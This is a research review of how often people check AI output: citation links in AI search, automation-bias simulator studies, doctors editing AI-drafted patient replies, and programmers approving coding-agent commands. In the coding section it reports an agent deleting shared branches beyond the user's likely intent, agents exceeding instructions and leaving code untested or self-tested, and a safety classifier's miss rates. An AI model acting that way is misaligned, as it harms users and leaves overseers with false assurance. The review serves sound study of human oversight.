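In most cases, people probably doubted the answer before they checked its citations. The software had chosen the valid citations for their relevance to the answer, so most of them should have given people little reason to lose trust. Random citations did give people a reason, but they didn't lower trust in later answers. A disappointing check could still have lowered the rating of the answer being checked.

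Other evidence fits the theory less well. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who gave higher trust ratings clicked slightly more, although they spent about a second less on each answer for every extra point of trust. The clicks could have been anywhere on the page, so they are a poor measure of checking. But in the Reuters Institute's survey, people who trust AI answers also said they click more. People open links out of interest as well as suspicion, and the theory applies only to clicks made to test the answer.

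### Do links help people reject wrong answers?

A higher trust rating doesn't necessarily mean people accept more errors. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that measured acceptance directly. 308 US adults answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Half of its answers came with three links to real, relevant pages, most of which were accurate. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

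When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 78% of people agreed with it if it had no links, compared with 68% if it did. Links also reduced agreement with wrong answers that included an explanation, but by less. They didn't make people more suspicious of correct answers. The researchers assigned the links at random, so this is good evidence that links to accurate pages can reduce overreliance.

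The experiment also found signs that links reassure people. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, links raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Some of this confidence was justified, because some people had read a source and corrected the mistake. But links also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question about these answers from 65% to 47%, even though most people hadn't opened a link. Twenty-nine participants said they had rejected answers because there were no links, although Theta was wrong just as often with links.

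Links may mainly benefit a minority of users. In this experiment, 189 of the 308 people never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37% of the time if they opened a link, 24% if they left the links closed, and 20% if there were no links. Even people who opened a link got the answer wrong 63% of the time in these cases. People who open links may be more careful anyway, so the difference between 37% and 24% doesn't measure the effect of clicking.

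These figures also show no sign that unopened links made people worse at spotting errors. If the links had falsely reassured people who didn't open them, those people should have got fewer than 20% right. They got 24%, even though many of the most careful participants had probably clicked and so weren't in this group.

Conditions in everyday use are less favourable than in this experiment. Participants opened a link for about a quarter of the answers that included links, whereas people in the Pew records did so on about 1% of visits to Google pages with an AI Overview. The experiment's links also led to better evidence than many AI products provide.

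### Can links help if almost nobody opens them?

Links that most readers ignore could still make AI systems more accurate, because outsiders can use them to find mistakes and embarrass the company responsible. Ouyang and Narechania graded 1,517 references from nine systems on qualities such as accuracy, relevance and how up to date they were. ChatGPT and Claude scored about 15.5 out of 20, and Tencent's Hunyuan scored 11.7. Researchers can make such comparisons only because the systems show their references.

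This pressure is probably weaker than it is for a book. Every reader of a book sees the same footnotes, so one who finds a false footnote can warn the others. A chatbot usually writes a new answer for each user, so the only person who can check a particular citation may be the one who asked the question. If that person finds a mistake, other users benefit only if the person reports it and the company fixes the cause. Many errors remain despite this pressure. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, even the best commercial model's sources failed to support about a quarter of its claims.

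## Do trained operators and clinicians check more than the public?

Trained operators check much more than the public, at least when someone has told them to check and the evidence is one click away. In two laboratory experiments, engineering students opened more than 90% of the readings they needed to test an automated diagnosis. Many still followed a wrong diagnosis, some after opening every reading that contradicted it. The evidence on doctors is mixed. In an experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors let most of the planted errors through, but doctors at work rewrite or ignore most of the drafts they receive.

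### A simulator that records each check

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology measured checking directly with AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. When a part such as a valve or sensor breaks, an alarm comes on and an automated aid displays a diagnosis. The operator can accept the diagnosis straight away or first compare it with raw data such as tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the software records which readings each person opened. Meanwhile, the operator has to note the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

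Each fault has its own pattern of readings, so the researchers could list the readings a person must see to confirm a diagnosis, usually two to four. They measured checking as the share of those readings that a person opened between the alarm and the decision. A student who opened three of the four would score 75%. This score measures how complete each check was, rather than the share of outputs that were checked or of people who checked.

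Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 engineering students. The students spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and had to pass a test on another day to take part. The researchers told them that a diagnostic aid was very reliable but not perfect, and warned them to cross-check every diagnosis before confirming it. The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis after 5 or 20 correct ones, depending on the group. Half of the students had seen it fail once at the start of the session.

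The researchers compared checking over time in the two groups of 22 students that worked with the aid longest. Students who hadn't seen the aid fail opened 92% of the readings they needed, compared with 97% for those who had. The final wrong diagnosis fooled 9 of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure, but only 2 of the 44 who had seen one.

Two other experiments with the same simulator had worse results. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested 23 students. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested 42 students with an aid and 14 without one. The researchers had warned the students in both experiments that the aid could fail.

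| Experiment | Readings opened while the aid was right | Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 60% | 74% |
| Manzey and colleagues | 93.5% | 43% |
| Reichenbach and colleagues, no earlier failure | 92% | 20% |
| Reichenbach and colleagues, one earlier failure | 97% | 4.5% |

The 60% isn't strictly comparable with the other figures, because Bahner and colleagues counted all the readings relevant to a diagnosis, which may include some that weren't needed.

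The fault that the aid got wrong was not especially difficult, since 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues diagnosed it correctly. Of the 42 students who had the aid, 24 did. Those who misdiagnosed it would probably have avoided the mistake on their own. But the aid had been right about the 18 earlier faults. Students who used it diagnosed nearly all of those correctly, while students without it got about 91% right. Over all 19 faults, students averaged about 18.6 correct diagnoses with the aid and 17.3 without it, so the aid helped overall even though its users checked it imperfectly.

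### Looking but not seeing

Of the 11 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, six had skipped some of the necessary readings and five had opened all of them. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided, and asked what the readings had shown. Three of the five said the nitrogen flow was normal, although it was much too low. A fourth couldn't recall how two of the readings compared. The fifth knew that the data contradicted the aid but couldn't clearly explain why they had followed it anyway.

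The researchers call this "looking but not seeing". A person opens the right readings out of habit but doesn't take in what they show. It was also common in Manzey and colleagues' experiment, where 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to check it.

The time students spent on each reading supports this explanation. While the aid was right, students who would later catch its mistake spent about as long per reading as those who would miss it. When the diagnosis was wrong, the students who caught it slowed down, and the others kept their usual pace. Noticing the contradiction may have caused the slowdown rather than resulted from it, but either way, the others checked the readings without reacting to the evidence.

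Skipped readings were a bigger problem when people checked less. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, about 80% of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis hadn't opened all the readings they needed. Students who caught the error had opened 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, while those who missed it had opened 49%. So opening the evidence matters a great deal, but once nearly everyone opens it, many of the remaining errors come from how people read it.

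A click on an AI's source also shows only that someone opened the page. A person who opens sources out of habit may still miss that one contradicts the answer, so even the low click rates for AI search include some visits in which the person didn't compare the source with the answer.

### Students and pilots with other instruments to consult

In an earlier series of experiments for NASA, the evidence was already on the screen, whereas AutoCAMS users had to click to open it. Skitka's *Automation* describes a simple flight simulator that 80 undergraduates used, half of them with an automated aid. The students had to steer with a joystick, watch four gauges and report their position as they passed points on a map. The aid told its users when to press a button, but it missed 6 of 100 events and gave wrong instructions on 6 other occasions. The researchers told the students who had the aid that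 it could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events that it failed to announce (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its 6 wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter of these students followed all 6. As in AutoCAMS, the aid still helped overall, with its users responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

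Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. The constant steering may also have left students little attention for the gauges. Too much faith in the aid's accuracy doesn't explain the errors well, because students had perfect evidence in front of them and underestimated the aid. On average they guessed that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the actual rate was 94%.

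Professional pilots made a similar mistake. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used a flight simulator to test pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Aviation Today (2000) reports that on flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all of them shut down the engine. Afterwards, the same pilots said in a questionnaire that the warning alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Surveys that ask professionals how they check can therefore be as misleading as surveys of the public.

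### What warnings, training and experience of failure change

The AutoCAMS experiments can't measure the effect of a warning, because every student received one. Skitka tested this in another flight experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. A third group also had to verify every instruction, and was warned that people tend to rely too much on such aids and make two particular kinds of error.

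| What the students learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could verify the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must verify them | 3.31 |
| They must verify them, and what errors people usually make | 2.59 |

The difference between "could" and "must" may be due to chance, but the group that learned about the errors did better than both of the others. Even so, that group followed 43% of the wrong instructions and was no better at noticing events that the aid missed. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference. Adding a second crew member who was also responsible for watching the instruments didn't help either, but the co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems at the same time, so they couldn't watch the instruments continuously.

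Seeing the aid fail had a larger effect. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, the share of students fooled fell from 20% to 4.5% after a single early failure. These percentages rest on only 11 errors, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The students slowly regained trust in the aid as it gave more correct diagnoses, but they kept opening nearly all the necessary readings.

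People who experience one kind of failure seem to learn to check only for that kind. During training, Bahner and colleagues had half of their students experience two faults for which the aid gave no alarm, and only told the other half that failures were possible. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 80% of the students who had only been told about failures didn't notice it in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. The two groups did about equally well at the next missed alarm, because by then everyone had experienced one. But students who had learned to watch for missed alarms didn't check the aid's diagnoses any more thoroughly, and were just as likely to follow the wrong one. In earlier work that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but didn't watch more closely for missed alarms.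 If users of language models learn in the same way, someone who has caught an invented reference may look up references more often but still accept the model's summaries without checking them.

A long run of correct outputs might have the opposite effect. Reichenbach and colleagues draw on the idea of learned carelessness, in which people who skip a check, save effort and suffer no harm become more likely to skip the next one. This may help explain why complacency is more common with highly reliable systems. Some of the Americans who told Kelley and colleagues they had stopped checking AI answers described something similar.

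The AutoCAMS results give this idea only limited support. In the group that hadn't seen a failure, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, but the share of necessary readings that students opened didn't fall significantly. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow the wrong one than those who had seen 5. Manzey and colleagues did find that students gradually opened fewer of the readings that were relevant but not strictly necessary. A session of about two hours may be too short to show the effect of months of reliable service.

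The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias affects experts and teams as well as beginners, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. That is consistent with these experiments, in which lessons about typical errors and first-hand experience of failure reduced mistakes but did not eliminate them.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Many hospitals now use language models to draft replies to patients' online messages. A doctor can edit each draft and is supposed to catch any errors before sending it. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages with AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained planted errors.

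According to the medical reference service epocrates, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. For any given error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with it adequately, which implies that only about a quarter to a third corrected it. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

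Between 13 and 15 doctors failed to fix the error in a faulty draft, but only 7 to 9 sent the draft unchanged, so some must have edited the text and left the error in place. A hospital that counted every edited draft as checked would overestimate how much its doctors check.

The doctors did no better than members of the public in the experiment with the fictional AI system Theta, where a similar share of people accepted wrong answers that came without an explanation. The tasks were too different for a precise comparison, and a medical error may be harder to spot than a wrong answer to a factual question. Still, these results don't suggest that professional training alone makes people good at catching AI errors.

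Training in using language models doesn't remove the problem either. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared doctors who received error-free advice from a language model with doctors whose advice contained errors. The doctors could choose whether to consult the model. Participants had to be registered as doctors in Pakistan and have had at least ten hours of instruction in using ChatGPT or a similar model, according to FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*.

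Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare technology, reports that the group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the group with flawed advice scored about 14 percentage points less. The share of correct first-choice diagnoses was also 18.3 points lower with flawed advice. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial measured the harm done by bad advice, although Patel presents it as the harm done by using AI. All the doctors had received training, so the results can't show whether they would have done worse without training.

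Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish its credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

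| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The image was in front of them, so they didn't have to open a link or search a database for evidence. As in AutoCAMS, having the evidence in view didn't ensure that people used it.

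Similar errors occur in the treatment of real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medicine, cites a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots. They rejected most of the errors, a better result than in the mammogram experiment. Clinicians may find it easier to question an established technology whose mistakes they know than a new system that has just been right ten times in a row.

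### What doctors do with AI drafts at work

Doctors at work seem much less willing to accept AI drafts than the experiment by Biro and colleagues might suggest. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer records of 75 health professionals in New York over about ten months. These professionals used only 19.4% of the drafts. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, which gave staff more text to read.

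*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports on 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting who sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started 58% of the messages from the AI's draft and wrote the rest from scratch. In 43% of the messages that started from a draft, they kept more than a tenth of its words, so only about a quarter of all messages contained that much of the AI's text.

One message concerned a patient who had recently had norovirus and was due to send in a stool sample. The AI's draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician saw that the sample was for a test of calprotectin, a marker of gut inflammation, and advised waiting four weeks after the virus. The clinician also explained what would happen if the result was high. The draft was fluent and on topic, but seeing what was missing required knowledge of the patient's case.

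*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found the same pattern in trials at other hospitals. Few clinicians adopted the drafts, and nearly all needed editing before anyone could send them. Many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

Heavy editing and low use of AI drafts probably stop many errors from reaching patients, but they don't show how often doctors check the drafts. A doctor who deletes a draft unread hasn't checked it, and neither has one who only makes the tone friendlier. A doctor who writes a new answer from the patient's record has consulted independent evidence, even if none of the AI's words remain. The share of AI text that remains doesn't distinguish between these cases or show how many errors were in the drafts that doctors kept.

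*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also provides good evidence that doctors didn't adopt a chatbot's text wholesale. The trial compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. A computer program could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and they didn't differ significantly in areas such as diagnosis, tests and treatment. But the doctors may have accepted correct advice that matched what they would have written anyway, and the comparison doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong assessment.

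### Why laboratory checking does not carry over to a busy desk

The students in AutoCAMS had unusually good conditions for checking. They knew which readings would settle the question, could open each one with a click, and had just been told to check. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the average time from the alarm to a correct repair order was under half a minute, including any checking. A doctor who wants to check a drafted message may have to search through years of notes, test results and prescriptions without knowing which of them matter.

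The simulator results provide some evidence that people check less when checking is harder. Students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when a diagnosis required only two. When they also had to operate the controls to rule out another fault, they completed 91.1% of the necessary steps. The drop was largest among students whose aid would carry out the whole repair once they approved it. Most of them still opened the readings, but they tended to skip the work with the controls. Even these harder checks were short compared with reading a patient's record.

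*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. The AutoCAMS students had only two small extra tasks, while a doctor may have dozens of other messages and a waiting room full of patients. A high checking rate in the simulator shows what trained people can do when checking is their main job, but doctors in a clinic rarely have that much time for it.

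Dartmouth researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer correcting an AI-drafted reply to a patient than they would need to write it themselves (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth, 2026). They analysed 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, and compared AI-written replies with real ones. When correcting takes longer, a doctor saves time only by ignoring the draft or by sending it without correcting it properly.

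## Do programmers check the code and commands of AI agents?

Programmers check an AI agent's plans and finished code more closely than the commands it asks to run. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to act. In an Anthropic experiment, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Most developers say they review the code agents deliver, but in a laboratory study, programmers fixed only 39% of the errors that the supplied tests didn't reveal.

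Programming should be one of the easiest settings in which to check AI output. Programmers can run a program immediately to see whether it works. Tests, short programs that compare the code's results with the expected ones, often finish in seconds. Editing software can also show an agent's changes line by line in a view called a diff, so programmers don't have to search for them.

### Three points at which a programmer can check

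A coding agent takes an instruction such as "add a login page", then reads files, edits them and runs commands until the task is finished. Before it starts, it can present a plan for the programmer to approve or reject. While it works, it can show a permission prompt before each action. Afterwards, the programmer can read the changes to the code, run tests or try the program. On a shared project, the changes usually arrive as a pull request, which is a proposal to add them to the main code. Other developers can comment on it before the changes are merged.

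Reviewing the finished code is too late to stop a command that deletes a database or sends a password to an outside server, and the command may leave no trace in the code. A sensible plan can also lead to a harmful command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate versions of a project). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

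### How users respond to permission prompts

When Anthropic introduced auto mode as an alternative, Claude Code asked by default for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts and warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many clicks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

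Many users have also reduced how many approval prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing approval for some shell commands. About 5% had approved every shell command, and another 43% had approved programs such as Python that can run almost any code, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who checks every command perfectly will still approve 99.9% of them.

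Some users may have replaced approvals with interruptions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it 750 times. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Interrupting can stop an agent heading in the wrong direction, but a command that deletes files may finish before anyone can interrupt it.

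### An experiment with one dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out what people do when a permission prompt is dangerous. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, but no dangerous command actually ran.

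143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier behind its "auto mode", an AI model that checks actions before they run. It blocked 937 (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, the testers would have added only 6 refusals to the classifier's 937, and 110 dangerous commands would still have got through.

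Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but people who reached 50 prompts before the dangerous one may have been clicking faster from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random.

The testers also had less reason to refuse than developers normally do. They weren't working in their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command deleted a file, and some may have guessed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. People would probably be more careful with their own work. But even if they refused three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve about 59% of the dangerous commands.

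Anthropic published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans from 14 August 2026. The company sells the agent and benefits when customers let it run for longer. Its comparison also leaves out how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier test that Anthropic described, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. These cases are subtler than a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

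Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

People did much better in an experiment with fewer and clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people from outside the software industry to approve or deny 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Each prompt described an action, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, in plain language. Participants blocked about 60% of the seven actions that went beyond the user's instructions. Such actions made up more than a third of the prompts, which gave participants good reason to stay alert.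 The tasks differ too much from Anthropic's to show how much the clearer wording helped.

### What developers say about approving actions

Developers describe themselves as more attentive than the experiment suggests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission prompts. About 48% said they read the prompts carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time.

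About 77% of respondents said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. However, the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands that looked unusual, even though this selective checking could work well for such commands.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its commands as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the research platform Prolific. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of an agent's code, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could be due to chance.

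Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to be enough to make developers check closely either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but it doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

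### Why one plan gets more attention than a hundred prompts

A programmer can check a plan in much less time than the actions that follow from it. If reading a permission prompt properly takes 10 seconds, 100 prompts take about 17 minutes, spread over 100 interruptions. The programmer might read the plan for the same task in two or three minutes and then turn to other work.

Plans are also easier to judge. A programmer can compare a plan with what they wanted, whereas a prompt usually contains a command whose effects they have to work out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but, if approved, allows whatever code the file contains to run. The paper analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. Prompts that gave users too little information contributed to 31 of the incidents, and automatic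 approval contributed to 80. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that plans and diffs give users the most information, while most approval prompts in current products show a single line of raw command text.

Programmers also have more to gain from checking an agent's plan than from checking its individual commands. Changing the plan before the agent starts can save hours of rework. Most commands are harmless, so reading one closely usually changes nothing. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene in an agent's work, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

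These answers also suggest that the gap between 39% and 3% exaggerates the difference in scrutiny. A plan contains many decisions, and a programmer may reject one that has no errors because they prefer another design or have changed their mind. Anthropic hasn't reported an experiment with errors planted in plans, so it's unclear whether users would catch more than 13.6% of such errors.

### How closely developers review finished code

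In surveys, most developers say they review what an agent has written. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, about 74% of respondents said they review an agent's changes by hand. Wu and colleagues found that 52% of developers carefully review most or all of the code, and 56% inspect diffs. But 51% said it was hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

Records from GitHub, a website where developers share and review code, show less visible review. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) analysed 9,427 pull requests (proposed code changes) written with four popular agents up to August 2025. Developers accepted 6,819 of them, and only 1,501 of those (22%) had any review comments. About three-quarters of the pull requests went in unchanged. Occasional contributors to a project were more likely than its core developers to accept an agent's code without running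 the automated tests. Reviewers can read code without commenting, so the share that somebody read is probably well above 22%.

For *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) recorded the screens of ten experienced developers as they used GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar program for up to two and a quarter hours. The researchers sorted the developers into four groups by results and understanding. The groups spent between 0.7% and 7.7% of their time browsing the source code, not counting time spent reviewing the agent's proposed changes. One person accounted for most of the highest figure. Another developer, whose program passed 112 of the 136 tests that the researchers supplied, couldn't explain the solution and said, "I didn't really look at any files."

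Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code may not make them more thorough. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code written entirely by people, some of it falsely labelled as AI-written. Participants looked at the code with that label for longer, but their eyes moved across it in jumps of similar length, which suggests they didn't read it in finer detail. The study didn't measure how many faults they found.

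### Errors that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured whether programmers check an agent's code. Each of 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it contained an error that the tests missed. The researchers had explained that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

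Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time fixing it.

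A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one with failing tests, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but the pattern differs from that in the AutoCAMS simulator, where students who had seen one early failure kept checking throughout the session.

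### Who writes the tests?

Developers often leave testing to the agent. Wu and colleagues asked developers about 11 kinds of work. More of them gave agents a high degree of independence in testing (53%) than in any other kind, and the fewest did so in planning (34%). In the recordings by Qiao and colleagues, the groups that most often asked the agent to check its own work spent the least time running tests themselves. There is little direct evidence on how often developers write their own tests for an agent's code.

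An agent that writes tests for its own code may repeat its mistake in the tests. Suppose a shop wants to give a discount on orders of £50 or more, but the agent's code gives it only on orders above £50. If the agent writes a test that checks for no discount on an order of exactly £50, the test passes even though the code is wrong. The test can reveal a crash or a typing error, but not the agent's misreading of the request. A programmer could catch the mistake by writing even one test from the original request, or by reading the expected results in the agent's tests.

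Agents' tests may also avoid the parts of a program where faults are likely. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites a study in which 36% of agents' code changes added or altered mocks, compared with 26% of people's. A mock is a simple stand-in for a real component, such as a payment service. Mocks make tests faster, but a test that uses one can pass even if the program fails with the real component.

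*Soei* (2026), which proposes a tool for tracking when agents leave their final code untested, examined 893 episodes of everyday use in which an agent changed code. In about a quarter of them, the agent finished without any check after its last edit. When agents did check their work, they mostly just ran the program, and formal tests made up only 4.5% of their checks. A programmer who accepts an agent's statement that the work is finished may therefore be wrongly assuming that the agent tested it.

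## Why do people skip a check that would be easy?

People often skip a check because they expect it to take more time than it saves, and they are often right. In experiments, they accept fewer wrong answers when checking is easier or when they have more to lose from a mistake. But they can badly underestimate how often an AI is wrong, and the harm from a missed error often falls on somebody else.

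### When is a check worth making?

A check pays for itself if

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, q is the chance that the check reveals the error, L is the loss that catching it would avoid, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose an AI summary has a 5% chance of containing a mistake, a check would reveal the mistake 80% of the time, and putting it right later would take an hour. The check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes, so it isn't worth making if it takes five. But if the mistake is a false citation in a court filing and would cost the lawyer 50 hours, the same check saves two hours on average.

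Many checks take more effort than they seem to. Clicking on a link takes a second, but finding the relevant passage and comparing it with the answer may take several minutes. Checks also often fail. In a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people answered questions with ChatGPT's help. When ChatGPT was wrong and people checked its sources, they reached the correct answer seven times but still accepted the wrong one four times.

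People can also choose how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculated the best checking time for a reader who needs five minutes on average to find an error, ten minutes to fix it, and ten hours to deal with it later if it slips through. This reader should check only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. The best checking time is about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts are wrong and 9 minutes if 5% are. In this model, the reader checks less as the AI improves, so a better AI saves time but doesn't improve the finished work until its error rate falls below 0.85%.

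### Do people respond to the cost of checking?

The main experimental evidence comes from five online experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI's accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people who saw the route could catch the error by following it instead of solving the maze themselves.

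The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in smaller ones, which are easy to solve anyway, so the route saves little effort. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't reduce overreliance even in large mazes, because people had to trace each step. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

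These results don't fully separate people who skipped the check from people who tried it and failed. Another of the experiments changed the pay but kept the mazes equally hard. People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, so some of those who followed the AI for one cent could have caught its errors but didn't make the effort.

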